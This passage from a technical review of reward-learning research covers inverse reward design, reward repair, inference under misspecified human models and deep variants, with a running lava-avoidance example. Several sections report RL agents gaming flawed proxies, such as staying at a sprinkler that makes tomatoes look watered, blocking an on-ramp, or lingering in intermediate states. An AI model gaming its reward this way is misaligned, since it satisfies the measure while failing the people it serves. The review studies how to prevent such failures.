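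The researchers chose a true reward, showed participants the path it produced and asked them to write a reward that would reproduce it, so the participants weren't expressing their own wishes. This let the researchers measure regret exactly, but participants didn't have to work out what the robot should do, which is a difficult part of a designer's job. A designer who hasn't been shown the right path may accept a poor one.

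In the grid study, everyone did the independent task first. Practice should have helped them with the joint task, so the order probably put independent design at a disadvantage, though tiredness could have had the opposite effect. The robot-arm study varied the order and found the same pattern.

#### When dividing the work helps

The original five maps suited the method because each contained only some of the terrains. Three further studies, with 80 people each, varied the maps. Across these studies, the method reduced time by 25.7 percent and regret by 43.6 percent, both smaller reductions than with the original maps.

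Independent design helped most when a map contained three or four of the five terrains. When every map contained all five, the designer had to consider every weight each time, so dividing the work saved little. With only two, the trade-off was trivial under either method. Independent design had lower regret overall with three, five, seven or nine maps, but the time saving was significant only with five.

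The researchers also found that maps that are easier for the designer tend to be less useful to the robot. If many different rewards produce the right path, the designer soon finds one, but the robot learns little from it. A reward takes longer to find when only a narrow range works, but it is likely to be close to the true reward. Regret was lowest on these harder maps, although independent design no longer had a significant advantage on them.

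### Letting the system choose the environment

Ratner and colleagues picked the maps themselves and left open how to choose a good subset from a large collection. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has the system choose the environments. The designer writes a reward for the environments chosen so far, and the system updates its posterior and proposes another environment. The designer then revises the reward or writes one for the new environment alone.

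The system again maximizes expected information gain, now by choosing which environment to propose. In the grass example, a grid where weights of −2 and −20 lead to the same path would give it no information, so it would propose one where they lead to different paths. In such a grid at least one plausible reward must be wrong, and it may well be the one the designer has just written. The system therefore tends to find edge cases for the current proxy, although it never searches for failures directly.

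He and Dragan tested this in a simple driving simulator, where a car had to merge into the left lane among two other cars and two traffic cones. The development set had about 274,000 possible arrangements, too many for a designer to check. For each proposal, the system compared 64 of these arrangements using 500 candidate rewards, which took about four minutes.

With simulated designers, the method led to lower regret than choosing arrangements at random or choosing those with the most obstacles close to the car (p < 0.05). Crowded scenes were often less useful because earlier rewards already handled them. One informative proposal was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward caused a crash.

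Fourteen robotics experts then designed rewards for the way they themselves would like the car to drive. Their true rewards were unknown, so He and Dragan counted seven kinds of violation, including collisions, leaving the road and driving too slowly. The 36 designs covered all three ways of choosing environments, and those that used information gain led to the fewest violations on average. Some of the edge cases that the experts rated highest involved none of the seven violations. In several of these, the car narrowly avoided a collision, which a designer would want to know about but the count would miss. The experts all came from the researchers' own institution, and the count measures general driving quality rather than how well each reward matched its designer's wishes.

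The method could help with Alice's lava if her simulator can generate it. Someone would have to know that lava exists, but nobody would need to have decided what it was worth. Alice would see Rob drive into it and could add a feature for it. The system would then reinterpret all her earlier proxies with the new feature included. If the simulator has no lava, the system can't propose a world that contains any. He and Dragan note that a robot may fail in unanticipated ways if the development environments don't cover those it will meet later.

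#### Choosing the question and the environment together

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines both remedies. It asks people which of two paths they prefer and designs the environment where the paths appear. For each possible environment, it draws candidate rewards from its posterior, finds a good path under each and picks the most informative pair. An outer search then looks for the environment whose best pair has the highest expected information gain. For example, it can change a road on the map from grass to gravel to learn about terrain preferences.

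In simulation, the correlation between the inferred and true rewards reached 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.979 for carrying coffee across a cluttered table and 0.906 for making deliveries through a street network. Removing either half of the method made the system less accurate or slower to learn.

Tung and colleagues also had 25 people answer six questions per task. CRED's median correlation was 0.97 on the table task and 0.78 on the delivery task. A version with random environments and paths reached 0.75 and 0.57, although the difference on the table task was not statistically significant. Participants also found CRED's questions easier to answer. But the researchers had told them what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, so the study again tested how well people could convey a preference they had been given.

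### Correcting the proxy instead of interpreting it

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, also start from a flawed proxy and ask for comparisons, but they do not try to infer what the designer meant by it. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, learns a correction g and adds it to the proxy r̃:

r̂ = r̃ + g

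Each round has three steps:

1. Train a policy on the current version of the reward.
2. Collect k runs of that policy and k runs of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations, and ask a person to compare every run of one with every run of the other.
3. Adjust g to fit the answers.

Many corrections would fit the same answers, so the method favours small ones. As far as possible, it leaves the reward unchanged on pairs of runs that the proxy already ranks correctly, and on other pairs it lowers the reward of the worse run rather than raising that of the better one. Suppose the proxy gives option A 10 points, B 8 and C 3, but B is actually the best and A the worst. The reference policy always picks C, and the person says that C is better than A. If the method lowers A below 3, B has the highest reward and the agent correctly picks it after a single comparison.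 If the method raised C above 10 instead, the agent would pick C, as the reference policy does.

This preference for lowering rewards suits proxies that reward bad behaviour too highly, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider the usual cause of reward hacking. The method can also stop too early. Once the proxy correctly ranks the agent's choice above the reference policy's, there may be nothing to prompt further correction, even if a better option exists.

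The researchers tested the method in four environments with known faults in their proxies:

| Environment | What the proxy leads to | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato garden (gridworld) | The agent stays at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | 361 |
| Highway traffic | Self-driving cars block the on-ramp to keep the average speed high | 361 |
| Insulin dosing | The agent cuts the cost of treatment at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
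| Pandemic policy | Strict lockdowns continue when infections are low | 6,241 |

They compared reward repair with methods that learn a reward from scratch and with other ways of repairing a proxy. They first ran each method three times and later added six more runs. In every environment except traffic, reward repair was significantly better than each alternative after at least one round of comparisons. After the first round, no alternative was significantly better in any environment.

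The tomato garden, a variant of one of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, shows why starting from a proxy can help. A method that learned from scratch was given 1,800 comparisons, and in many of them the better run visited more tomatoes. It learned to reward entering any cell with a tomato, so its agent stayed on one tomato and never watered the rest. The original proxy already rewarded watering and was wrong mainly about the sprinkler.

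A program also answered all of these comparisons, because asking experts would have cost too much. Even the tomato garden needs 361 judgments per round, each comparing two 100-step runs, whereas Active Inverse Reward Design asked 20 questions in total. The method also performed worse in the garden when the simulated answers were noisy enough that a pair previously judged correctly 90 percent of the time was judged correctly 75 percent of the time.

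Reward repair and inverse reward design suit different mistakes. Inverse reward design assumes that the proxy works well in the environment it was written for. That assumption is false in the tomato garden, where the agent goes to the sprinkler during training, so the method would infer that the designer probably wanted the agent there. Reward repair doesn't make this assumption, so it can correct the mistake once someone compares the runs. However, it needs the proxy to contain some useful information. When the researchers started it from a random reward in the garden, it didn't get close to the best performance.

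Reward repair gives less protection against mistakes that training can't reveal, because it returns a single corrected reward and no posterior. If lava never appears in the runs, none of the comparisons cover it, but the corrected reward still assigns it a value. The agent has no way to detect that this value is unchecked, so it has no reason to slow down or ask.

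## The assumptions the inference depends on

The robots in these experiments avoided lava and vases under conditions that the researchers had set up. To expect the same from robots elsewhere, one has to accept four premises about the person whose goals the robot infers:

- The person errs at random around a good choice.
- The robot knows which options the person was choosing among.
- The true reward is in the robot's hypothesis space.
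- The robot's prior is sensible wherever the evidence can't tell candidate rewards apart.

A few gridworld experiments tested one of these premises by breaking it, but most built them in.

### Errors that follow a pattern

In the designer model of inverse reward design, Alice makes small mistakes more often than large ones, and her mistakes have no other pattern. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this error model is simple and implicitly treats her errors as independent.

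When a robot combines several proxies, the inference depends on the errors in them being independent. Suppose Alice writes one proxy for each of five environments. In each environment, the route she wants is worth 2 points more to her than the alternative, but under a wrong candidate reward the alternative is worth 2 points more. With β = 1, a single mistaken proxy favours the wrong reward by odds of about 7 to 1, and the four correct proxies easily outweigh it. But if the same misunderstanding leads her to the wrong route in all five, the odds in favour of the wrong reward reach about 22,000 to 1.

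One such misunderstanding is to reward a means as if it were the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream for their health. An assistant that mistakes this for a taste for vegetables will cook more of them, when it should look for healthier ice cream.

They show how much harm the confusion can do in a world with just three states. The agent starts in a common state, and each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε. It then enters a middle state, where it loses 1 point for each step it spends there. It can stay there indefinitely or move on to the goal, which is worth M points, before returning to the start.

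With ε = 0.01 and M = 20, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the designer sees the middle state as progress and rewards it with +1 instead of −1. Under this proxy, a full round earns about 0.21 per step, but staying in the middle state earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

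Marklund and colleagues define this kind of proxy as a mixture of reward and value:

r̂ = (1 − d) r + d V

Here V is the value of a state, the reward the person expects to follow from it, and d is the degree of confusion. Rescaling r̂ or adding a constant to it makes no difference. In the example, the middle state's value is almost as high as the goal's because the agent nearly always goes on to reach the goal. A proxy with d just above 6 percent is enough to trap the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any minimum degree of confusion, the agent ends up at −1 per step if M is large enough and ε small enough.

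They expect similar trouble wherever the agent can rarely revisit the states people want but can easily linger in states that lead to them. The boat that circled its targets fits this pattern. So does a simulated cyclist that earned reward for moving closer to a goal and learned to circle the goal instead of reaching it. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung.

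Inverse reward design can tolerate this error in some training environments, because Assumption 1 concerns the behaviour a proxy produces, not its weights. If the agent can't linger in the middle state during training, it visits the middle state and the goal once each per round. Rewards of −1 and 20 then fit the evidence exactly as well as +1 and 18. Both stay in the posterior, and the agent can be careful when it reaches a world where lingering is possible. But if it can already linger in training and the designer never checks, the agent infers that she wanted it to linger, as with the sprinkler in the tomato garden.

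A designer who watches the agent will notice that it never finishes its task. Marklund and colleagues accept that a well-meaning developer would fix such a fault, but point out that the agent might then pursue another means that the reward overvalues. In the Hungry-Thirsty grid, a bonus for being halfway to a meal also overvalues a means to an end.

Asking people to compare paths can introduce the same confusion. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) describe a grid with treasure in one corner. Standard methods assume that people judge a path by the reward collected along it, so they should be indifferent between two paths that both stop short of the treasure. But people are likely to prefer the path that ends closer, so the method assigns reward to cells near the treasure.

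Marklund and colleagues prove that, when people judge single steps this way, the standard method learns each state's value instead of its reward. In the three-state world with ε = 0.01, that traps the agent for any M above about 1.01. A more accurate model adds the value of a path's last state to the path's score, and Van Roy says a learner can infer both reward and value from people's choices. Marklund and colleagues warn that separating the two perfectly may be too difficult, and that confusing them slightly can be enough to do harm.

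The Lavaland experiments did not test this premise, because their proxy rewards were random or fixed and did not reflect how a designer chooses rewards. In the simulated tests of active inverse reward design, the premise was true by construction, because the program that answered the questions made exactly the random errors that the system assumed. The studies in which people set weights with sliders are better evidence, although the researchers had already shown participants the path to reproduce.

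### How much error the inference tolerates

No model of a person is exactly right, so a usable method has to tolerate some error. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out how much error inverse reinforcement learning can tolerate. Their results are directly relevant to RLSP and to the version of inverse reward design that works as if it had been given demonstrations, since both use inverse reinforcement learning.

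Skalse and Abate imagine an observer with unlimited data, who knows how often a person takes each action in each state. The observer assumes one rule linking rewards to behaviour, but the person follows another. The assumed rule is robust to this difference if the observer always infers a reward equivalent to the true one. Their weaker standard of equivalence requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and their stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

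| Rule the observer assumes | Differences that keep the optimal policies right | Differences that keep the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| The person acts optimally | None | None |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | Any rule under which the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| The person maximises reward plus randomness (causal entropy, as in RLSP) | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

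Someone who takes the best action 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks at random is not Boltzmann-rational, but an observer who assumes they are will still infer a reward with the right optimal policies. A wrong β does no harm with unlimited data, although it changes what an agent concludes from a single proxy.

All three rules require the correct discount, the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. Consider a reward that gives 900 points for entering a certain cell, −100 for each further step there and −1,000 for leaving. With a discount of 0.9, these amounts cancel exactly however long a person stays, so the person is indifferent to the cell. With a discount of 0.89, entering and staying is worth about 91 points, so a person with the same reward goes straight to it. An observer who assumes the wrong discount can therefore infer the wrong preference.

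Errors in the assumed transition probabilities cause similar problems. If an action is assumed to lead to either of two cells with equal probability, rewards of +1,000 and −1,000 for those cells cancel out. If the true probability of reaching the better cell is 0.51, the action has an expected reward of 20 points.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, although they had presumed in 2023 that it would. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank policies the same way, to 1, for opposite rewards. However small the error in the discount or the transitions, it is impossible to guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the true one. They describe rewards that far apart as nearly orthogonal,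 or almost unrelated.

They also prove that a tiny change in the observed behaviour can lead to a very different inferred reward. Suppose two routes differ by a single cell of grass. A Boltzmann-rational walker with β = 1 avoids the grass 50.025 percent of the time if the reward weight on grass is −0.001, and 49.975 percent if it is +0.001. A habit that shifts the walker's choices by a tenth of a percentage point can therefore reverse the sign of the inferred weight. This walker hardly cares about grass, but the theorem still holds when all the rewards in question are equally large.

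These are worst cases, and some of them need peculiar rewards like the one for the 900-point cell. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of possible rewards could rule out such cases, as long as the set still contains the true reward. The gridworlds were restricted in this way, since their rewards depended on a few features of each state and had to be the same for entering a cell as for staying in it.

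#### A more hopeful result

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, by Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan, also contains a worst-case proof, but its authors consider that case unlikely in practice. It requires a person whose habits depart from the assumed model at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data. Hong and colleagues then prove that, under two conditions, a small error in the model causes at most a proportionately small error in the reward:

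E‖ŵ − w*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

The left side is the expected squared distance between the inferred weights and the true ones. D measures how far the person's action probabilities are from the model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the states the person visits.

One condition is that a single set of weights explains the data best. The other is strong log-concavity, which roughly means that once raising a weight starts to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make that action more likely again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never lead them to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues admit that a simple navigation problem can break this condition.

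The constant c measures how strongly behaviour responds to the weights, and it can be very small. For a Boltzmann-rational walker whose two routes differ by one cell of grass, c is about 0.2 if the weight on grass lies between −1 and 1, and the error is at most about ten times D. If the weight can be as large as 10, c falls to about 0.00005 and the factor rises to about 44,000. A walker with such a strong preference almost always takes the same route, so its choices hardly show how strong the preference is.

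The paper's upper limit on D when the discount is wrong is loose too. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discounts of 0.9 and 0.89, it guarantees only that D is at most 7.3. D would be that large if the model gave a probability of 0.0007 to the actions a person always took.

The experiments were more encouraging than these limits. In three gridworlds, an observer inferred the reward for reaching a goal from the behavior of simulated people, who could also settle for a nearer waypoint with a reward of 1. Moves went astray 30 percent of the time, and the people either underestimated this risk or cared too much about the near future. The error in the inferred reward grew at most linearly with D.

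Hong and colleagues also collected play from ten people in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then mixed it into the assumed model in increasing amounts. The more closely the model matched the imitation, the smaller the error in the inferred reward. But in all these experiments the observer inferred only a single number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad.

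#### Where the two really differ

The theorems are compatible because Hong and colleagues get their guarantee by adding conditions. Skalse and Abate doubt that those conditions usually hold. They object that many rewards typically explain the same behaviour equally well, and that Hong and colleagues leave it unclear when to expect log-concavity.

They also disagree about how to measure error. Weights of 0.001 and −0.001 on grass are almost identical by Hong and colleagues' measure. If no other feature affects the reward, they are opposites by Skalse and Abate's measure, because an agent that maximises one seeks grass and an agent that maximises the other avoids it. Multiplying every weight by 100 produces a large error by Hong and colleagues' measure and none by Skalse and Abate's.

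Hong and colleagues' results are the better guide when there are only a few unknown quantities and the person's behaviour depends on all of them. In the lava example, by contrast, nothing that happens in Alice's training environment depends on lava's weight, so the data can't identify a single reward, and c is zero. Both conditions fail, so the guarantee doesn't cover the problem that inverse reward design was meant to solve.

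### Which options did the person have?

A choice is evidence of a preference only relative to the alternatives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

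Freedman and colleagues classify such mistakes by comparing the person's real options with the options the robot assumes. The letter in each class name shows whether the best option across both sets was open to the person (A) or existed only in the robot's assumption (B). The number shows whether the robot's set is too small (1), too large (2), or overlaps with the real one but misses some options and adds others (3). There is no B1, because a set that is too small can't include an option the person lacked.

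The experiments tested each class in four grids of 20 by 20 cells, where lava varied in intensity from 0 to 1. The robot knew the reward for the goal but had to infer the weight on lava and the reward or penalty for each time step. A simulated person demonstrated the best path in their own set, and the robot interpreted that path using the wrong set. Each class had six pairs of sets in each grid, making 24 trials per class. Regret is the true reward lost compared with a robot that knew the right set, so it can be negative if the mistake happens to help.

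| Class | The robot's assumed set | Best option open to the person? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Too large | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Overlapping | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the robot often ended up with an equally good plan despite the mistake. The mean for B3 was high because a few cases had very high regret, up to 24.7.

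#### Mistakes that cancel out

The results for A1 and A2 are exactly symmetric. Swapping the person's set with the robot's turns a case of A1 into a case of A2. If the person would pick the same path from either set, the swap also reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is then zero if the original and swapped assignments are equally likely.

The theorem covers A1 and A2 together and doesn't show that either is harmless on its own. Robots tended to be overconfident when their set was too small and underconfident when it was too large. A real robot may also make the same kind of mistake every time, and then its errors wouldn't cancel out.

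#### Inferring the opposite of the truth

In B3, the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set. Suppose someone who dislikes lava can only take a path with five cells of lava or one with six, and takes the path with five. The robot's set includes that path, but the robot wrongly believes that the alternatives were a path with one cell of lava and a path with none. It starts out considering weights of −1 and +1 on lava equally likely, and uses β = 1. The choice would raise the probability that the person dislikes lava to 73 percent if the robot knew the real options, but with the options it imagines, that probability falls to 0.5 percent.

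Freedman and colleagues found this reversal in one of their grids. The demonstrated path was longer and crossed more lava than any other path in the robot's set, so the robot inferred that the person was trying to maximise both length and lava. In a B2 version of this case, the robot's set also included the person's alternative, which was even worse than the demonstrated path. The robot then correctly inferred that lava was bad, but still wrongly inferred that the person liked long paths.

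They suggest assuming a large set of options, since this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. Their most realistic example, a fifth grid, shows the risk of this. The simulated person took "goal" to mean the end of the path and never considered a path that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere. The robot's set of options was too large because it included that path, so the robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected it, which gave a regret of 0.666.

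A mistake about the training environment could do the same to Rob. Alice's proxy gives lava a weight of zero. Suppose Rob wrongly believes that her training environment offered a short route with three cells of dirt and one of lava, and a long route with six cells of dirt. An agent following her proxy would have crossed the lava, so Rob infers that she wanted it to. If the only candidate weights for lava are +10 and −10, Rob becomes 99.9 percent certain that lava is good. The only error in his calculation is the list of routes. Worst-case planning is little help, because ten samples from this posterior would almost never include the right candidate.

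In the Berkeley gridworlds, this premise mostly held by design. The Lavaland agents were given the exact training environment, and RLSP was given every move open to Alice, although Shah and colleagues tested RLSP with wrong assumptions about how long she had been acting. Freedman and colleagues tested the premise directly, but with simulated people and mostly random sets of options, which they concede is not realistic.

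### When no candidate is right

Bayes' rule can only distribute probability among the reward functions the agent considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that inverse reward design can't be expected to work unless one of these reasonably approximates the true reward. In their example, a version of Lavaland, the agent sees each terrain as three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue in its colour. No linear function of those numbers is likely to represent the true reward well.

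In the paper's pictures, targets are yellow, grass is green and lava is red. If we simplify by treating these as pure RGB colours, yellow is red plus green, so under a linear reward a target's value must equal the sum of the values of lava and grass. If a target is worth +1 and grass −0.2, lava must be worth +1.2. No reward in the hypothesis space gives targets and grass the right values and also penalises lava.

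An agent that learned the values of targets and grass in training would then conclude that lava was even better than a target. Cautious planning couldn't prevent this, because all the remaining candidate reward functions would value lava above a target. In the usual lava case, the candidates assign lava conflicting values, which gives the agent a reason to be cautious.

More features would help, because a linear reward over 50 numbers per cell, as in the harder versions of Lavaland, can generally give four terrains any four values. But a larger space of rewards contains more that fit the same training behaviour, so the result depends more on the prior. A smaller space can exclude peculiar rewards like the one for the 900-point cell, though it may also exclude the true one.

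Most of the gridworlds satisfied this premise by giving the agent a feature for everything that mattered. Performance was worse in the two experiments that weakened it. One was the version of Lavaland with classifier outputs, and the other was the test of active inverse reward design in which the system wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear.

### What the prior decides

Alice's proxy can't change the relative odds of candidate reward functions that differ only on lava, so the prior determines how even a cautious agent treats lava.

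Suppose Rob's prior on the lava weight is a Gaussian centred on zero, and Rob plans for the worst of ten samples. The detour adds three cells of dirt, so Rob goes round the lava only if the lava weight is below −3 in at least one sample. With a standard deviation of 10, the chance is about 99 percent. With a standard deviation of 1, it is about 1 percent, so Rob nearly always drives into the lava. The proxy, training environment and planning rule are the same in both cases.

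Van Roy suggests that an agent should keep learning and ask when uncertainty creates a large risk. The genie who granted King Midas's wish could have asked whether the king wanted his food turned to gold too. But judging whether a risk is large also depends on the agent's prior. With a prior standard deviation of 1, Rob assigns only about a 0.1 percent chance to lava being bad enough to justify the detour, so it has little reason to ask.

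A designer could try to supply enough information that the prior hardly matters. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) measure this information in bits. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed reward based on outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large number of bits. Alice's choice between two proxies supplies at most one bit. The result covers an agent that plans with the average reward under its posterior, because that average is a fixed reward. It doesn't directly apply to an agent that asks questions while it acts.

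#### Whose uncertainty is it?

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues use the prior to represent the designer's uncertainty. Researchers often treat it as the agent's initial beliefs, which the designer has programmed in. Marklund and colleagues object that such a prior is part of the algorithm, so it makes little sense to judge the agent's behaviour by it.

Marklund and colleagues assume that a designer could write down her preferences exactly, given enough time. Until she does, she is uncertain which formula would express them. The researchers call this specification uncertainty, and distinguish it from ignorance about facts, such as how the world responds to an action.

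Alice may not know whether lava deserves −10 or −1,000, but she has no doubt that the reward should be negative. Rob's symmetrical prior gives lava an even chance of being good. With +10 and −10 equally likely, going round the lava loses Rob 3 points on average. Even if Alice were only 99 percent sure that −10 is right rather than +10, going round would gain her an average of 6.8 points.

An agent with Alice's prior would go around without a special rule for caution. But somebody, or perhaps a language model, would have to give it sensible beliefs about things the designer never considered.

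The same applies to preferences that have left no trace in a room. Marklund and colleagues give three reasons the world contains information about what people want: people have improved it, they will keep improving it, and evolution has fitted their preferences to conditions such as the oxygen in the air. RLSP uses only traces of what people have already done. A prior that breaking things in a lived-in room is probably bad could have protected the far-away vase without evidence from Alice's path.

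Lavaland's design made the problem of the prior easier, because the only new terrain was one that the true reward penalised. No map contained anything new and valuable, such as a pot of gold. The far-away vase was a fairer test. RLSP had almost no evidence there, so its estimate stayed near the centre of its prior, and the robot broke the vase.

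## Evidence from larger environments and language-model agents

Most of the experiments so far used worlds small enough for a program to list every state, with features that the researchers wrote by hand. A program can't list every state of a robot with moving joints, and a program that learns from video has no ready-made features. Researchers have since applied parts of the approach in such settings, but none of these projects used all of it.

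### Running the simulation backwards

RLSP infers preferences by summing over every past that could have led to the observed state. That is impossible when the state consists of continuous positions and velocities. Lindner and colleagues built Deep RLSP for such cases. It samples plausible pasts by simulating backwards in time from the observed state.

Simulating backwards from a state takes two learned models. An inverse policy predicts which action the person took just before reaching the state, and an inverse environment model predicts which state they took it from. Alternating between the two produces a path backwards in time. Lindner and colleagues trained both models on paths simulated forwards, where they knew what came before each state.

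Each adjustment of the reward then has three steps:

1. Simulate backwards from the observed state and average the feature counts of the resulting paths.
2. From the points where those paths end, simulate forwards with a policy trained on the current guess at the reward, and average the feature counts again.
3. Change the weights in proportion to the difference.

In symbols, with α as the size of the adjustment:

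w ← w + α (φ_backward − φ_forward)

Suppose the robot sees an intact vase but currently guesses that the person likes breaking vases. The forward paths will contain broken vases and the backward paths won't, so the adjustment lowers the weight on breakage.

Deep RLSP also learns its own features. A neural network called an autoencoder encodes each state as 30 numbers from which it can reconstruct the state, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. The network learns this encoding from random behaviour before the algorithm uses the observed state, because learning features and weights together from one state would produce a degenerate reward.

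The backward models make small errors that build up with each step, so Lindner and colleagues began with pasts one step long and lengthened them to ten. Extending them to 30 steps made the results worse. They also needed an exact simulator for the forward direction, because policies trained in a learned model of the world did not work in the real simulator.

#### Results with simulated robots

The tests used three robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: a pole balanced on a cart, a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, and a one-legged hopper. For each task, the researchers trained a policy on the true reward and gave Deep RLSP only a few states from that policy's runs. They then trained a new policy on the inferred reward and measured how much true reward it earned.

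They compared it with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a second network can't tell its behaviour from the expert's. GAIL received more information, because for each state it also saw the expert's action and the state that followed. The other comparison was the simple method that treats the observed states as goals, which had failed in several of the gridworlds. These are the average returns over three runs with ten observed states:

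| Task | Policy that supplied the states | Deep RLSP | Observed states as goals | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing the pole | 1,000 | 335 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah running forwards | 13,236 | 6,917 | 6,245 | −296 |
| Cheetah running backwards | 13,361 | 7,917 | 12,829 | −283 |
| Hopper, a fall ends the run | 3,274 | 47 | 159 | 813 |
| Hopper, a fall costs reward | 3,363 | 2,998 | 3,103 | 784 |

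Deep RLSP trained the cheetah to run both forwards and backwards, scoring more than half as much as the expert in each direction. Even with a single observed state, it scored 4,591 forwards and 5,730 backwards. GAIL solved only the pole task. On the hopper task, GAIL scored higher than Deep RLSP when a fall ended the run, but mainly because its policies stood still or toppled slowly, while Deep RLSP's policies hopped and fell.

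The pole-balancing result is less reliable than its average suggests, because the spread between runs is consistent with one near-perfect run and two failures. The researchers also had to include an expert's balancing runs in the data for the features and the backward model, because the pole fell too quickly under random actions.

The running tasks are weak evidence that simulating the past helps. Treating the observed states as goals worked about as well as simulating the past for running forwards, and far better for running backwards. The states include velocities, so a snapshot of a cheetah running backwards already shows the speed that earns reward.

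A harder test used two skills that another algorithm had discovered, balancing on the front leg and jumping. The simpler method produced nothing like the original skills. Given one state, Deep RLSP learned to balance on the front leg and move slowly forward, although it sometimes fell on its back. It needed 50 states to match the jumping relatively closely. The researchers judged these results by watching videos because their attempt to measure similarity was inconclusive.

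They also report that the inferred rewards for these skills worked only under light optimisation. When they trained new policies on the rewards for longer, the jumping became very erratic and the balancing cheetah tended to fall over or do forward flips. The inferred reward was itself a proxy, and it failed under stronger optimisation much as a designer's proxy does.

#### What dropped out

These robots were given no instructions, and their environments contained nothing they needed to avoid breaking. The observed states came from a policy that was maximising the true reward at the time, whereas the state of Alice's room resulted from her going about her own tasks. Lindner and colleagues say that Deep RLSP could also help an agent avoid side effects, but they tested this only in the original gridworlds, with feature learning switched off.

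Switching off feature learning made sense in those grids. A door there is only a location with nothing to distinguish it, so nothing would lead an autoencoder to learn a feature for it. An autoencoder could also fail to learn a feature for a vase that takes up a small part of a large room. No experiment has shown Deep RLSP protecting an object through a feature it learned.

### A posterior learned from pixels

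Deep RLSP returns a single reward, so it can't support cautious planning. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of keeping a posterior over rewards in large environments.

The obstacle is the one that slowed inverse reward design, where the agent has to solve a planning problem for every candidate reward. Bajgar and colleagues work in the opposite direction. Their method, QVIRL, represents uncertainty about Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Going from these values to a reward takes one line:

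R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

γ is the discount, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. If an action is worth 8, the best next action is worth 10, and the discount is 0.8, then the immediate reward must be 8 − 0.8 × 10 = 0. A neural network outputs the mean and spread of each value and how strongly any two values vary together. Training makes the demonstrator's actions probable while keeping the implied rewards close to a prior.

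#### Through the unknown tile or round it

One of their illustrations closely resembles Rob's choice about lava. In a small grid, the learner starts with nearly exact rewards for every cell except one on the right, for which its prior has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. It receives one demonstration, a path that would be sensible whether the robot should cut through that cell or go round it.

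A planner that uses the average reward cuts through from the cell below, because going up is worth 8.0 and going left is worth 5.2. If the planner instead subtracts two standard deviations from the average, going up is worth only 2.7, so it goes around.

The example shows that a learned posterior can support the same caution as in Lavaland. But the demonstrator gave real evidence about this world, and the posterior showed which cell was uncertain. QVIRL has no designer who writes a reward and no training environment that differs from the test environment, so the argument that Alice's failure to mention lava is no evidence of how she values it doesn't apply.

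Bajgar and colleagues also measured how much caution helped in 100 random 8-by-8 grids. Each learner received five demonstrations of five steps, so it had no direct evidence about most cells. In the scores below, 0 is the performance of a random policy and 100 is that of the best policy for the true reward. The last two columns show how each policy performs against 5,000 samples from a near-exact posterior.

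| Policy | True reward | Average over the posterior | Average over the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| QVIRL, planning by the average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, planning for the worst tenth | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| Best policy for the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

Planning for bad outcomes lowered QVIRL's average score by about 17 points and improved its score on those outcomes by less than one point, which is within the margin of error. A slower method that samples the posterior directly benefited slightly more from caution, with its worst-tenth score rising from 59.9 to 62.1. QVIRL's approximate posterior seems to be least accurate about unlikely rewards, which a cautious planner relies on.

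The bottom row quantifies the pot-of-gold objection. The truly best policy looks very risky under the posterior because it crosses cells that the demonstrations give little information about. A learner that avoids such cells can't find that policy.

#### Pong and Space Invaders

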